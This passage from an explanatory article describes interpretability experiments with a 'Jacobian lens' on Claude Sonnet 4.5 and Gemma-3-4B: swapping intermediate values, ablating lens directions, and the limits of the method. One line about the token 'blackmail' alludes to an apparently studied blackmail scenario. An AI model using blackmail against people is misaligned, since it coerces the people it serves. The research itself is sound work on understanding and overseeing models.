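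Changing the 42 at layer 79 could still alter the result, so the model had not finished the calculation four-fifths of the way through its layers. This fits the late-resolution account. The final layers do more here than put an existing answer into words, probably because the model can't add 7 until it has 42. However, the evidence comes from one calculation, and a difference between averages may fail even at layers that already represent the answer.

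Swapping intermediate values in Sonnet 4.5 shows that its layers compute with them. Replacing 42 with 63 made "70" the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead made it "133", which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen in a form that the lens does not capture.

### Fluent text and simple recall

Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the middle layers did not stop the model from continuing a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. The same replacement changed its answer from "Spanish" to "French" when the prompt asked for the language, and from "García Márquez" to "Victor Hugo" when it asked for an author who wrote in that language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all three tasks. A word in the lens may therefore have no effect on what the model writes next.

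In another task, Sonnet had to break lines at a consistent width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When Sonnet had to give the length of a line instead, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". The model evidently has the count in both cases, but uses the lens directions only when it has to report the count or reason with it.

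Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a range of layers. The strongest version of this reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero. Sonnet still did about as well as before on MMLU, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage, but much worse on translation, summarization and TriviaQA. It did better on school mathematics problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly.

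The results are unclear on whether recalling simple facts involves these representations, though Anthropic's summary of the research lists it among the abilities that don't. Accuracy fell sharply on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the answer, whereas MMLU lists the possible answers, so the model only has to recognize the right one. Swapping one country for another also redirected the model's answers for most one-step facts. This shows that the lens representation of a country can determine the answer, but not that the model needs it. There may be another route to the same fact, as the distributed-computation account would predict.

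The removal experiment also can't show when simple answers form. The researchers spared the ten tokens that the intact model was most likely to produce next, so that they would disrupt its reasoning but not its output. If the answer to a simple question was already present in the middle layers, they usually left it there. For fluent text and one-step recall, the final layers could therefore be either choosing the word or only converting a word already chosen into a token.

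### Limits of the lens and tests on other models

Gurnee and colleagues say the Jacobian lens captures the underlying representations only approximately. It has one direction per token, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens, and "blackmail" appears only as "black". These limits may explain some of the failed swaps, which were most common when the lens had barely shown the original concept. The failures with number words could mean that the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or that it represents them in directions that don't match their tokens.

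They also tried a "template lens", which derives a direction for a whole word from passages that the word would naturally complete. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with this lens changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which could not be done with the directions for the first tokens of the names. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers.

Some Jacobian lens readings make no sense even in the middle band, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognize. They also don't know whether concepts have yet to form in the first third of the layers or exist there in a form the lens can't read. The lens finds about 25 active words at a time, but Dehaene and colleagues point out that many may describe the same object or scene, so the number of separate ideas is probably smaller.

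Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on Claude because its weights are not public, but Gurnee and colleagues released code for building the lens on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model and contributed to the external commentary.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the Jacobian lens to the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, and then shows words such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" do not appear until after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. The unstated step is readable at about 62 percent depth with the Jacobian lens and after 76 percent with the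 logit lens. This matches the difference between the lenses in Claude, though a single prompt can't confirm the three bands.

The position of a swap matters as well as its depth. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped US states in the same Gemma model, the swap usually worked at the name of the city but rarely at the last position. The two-step swaps in Claude covered every position at once, so we can't tell from them whether the concept had its effect at the last position or earlier in the prompt.
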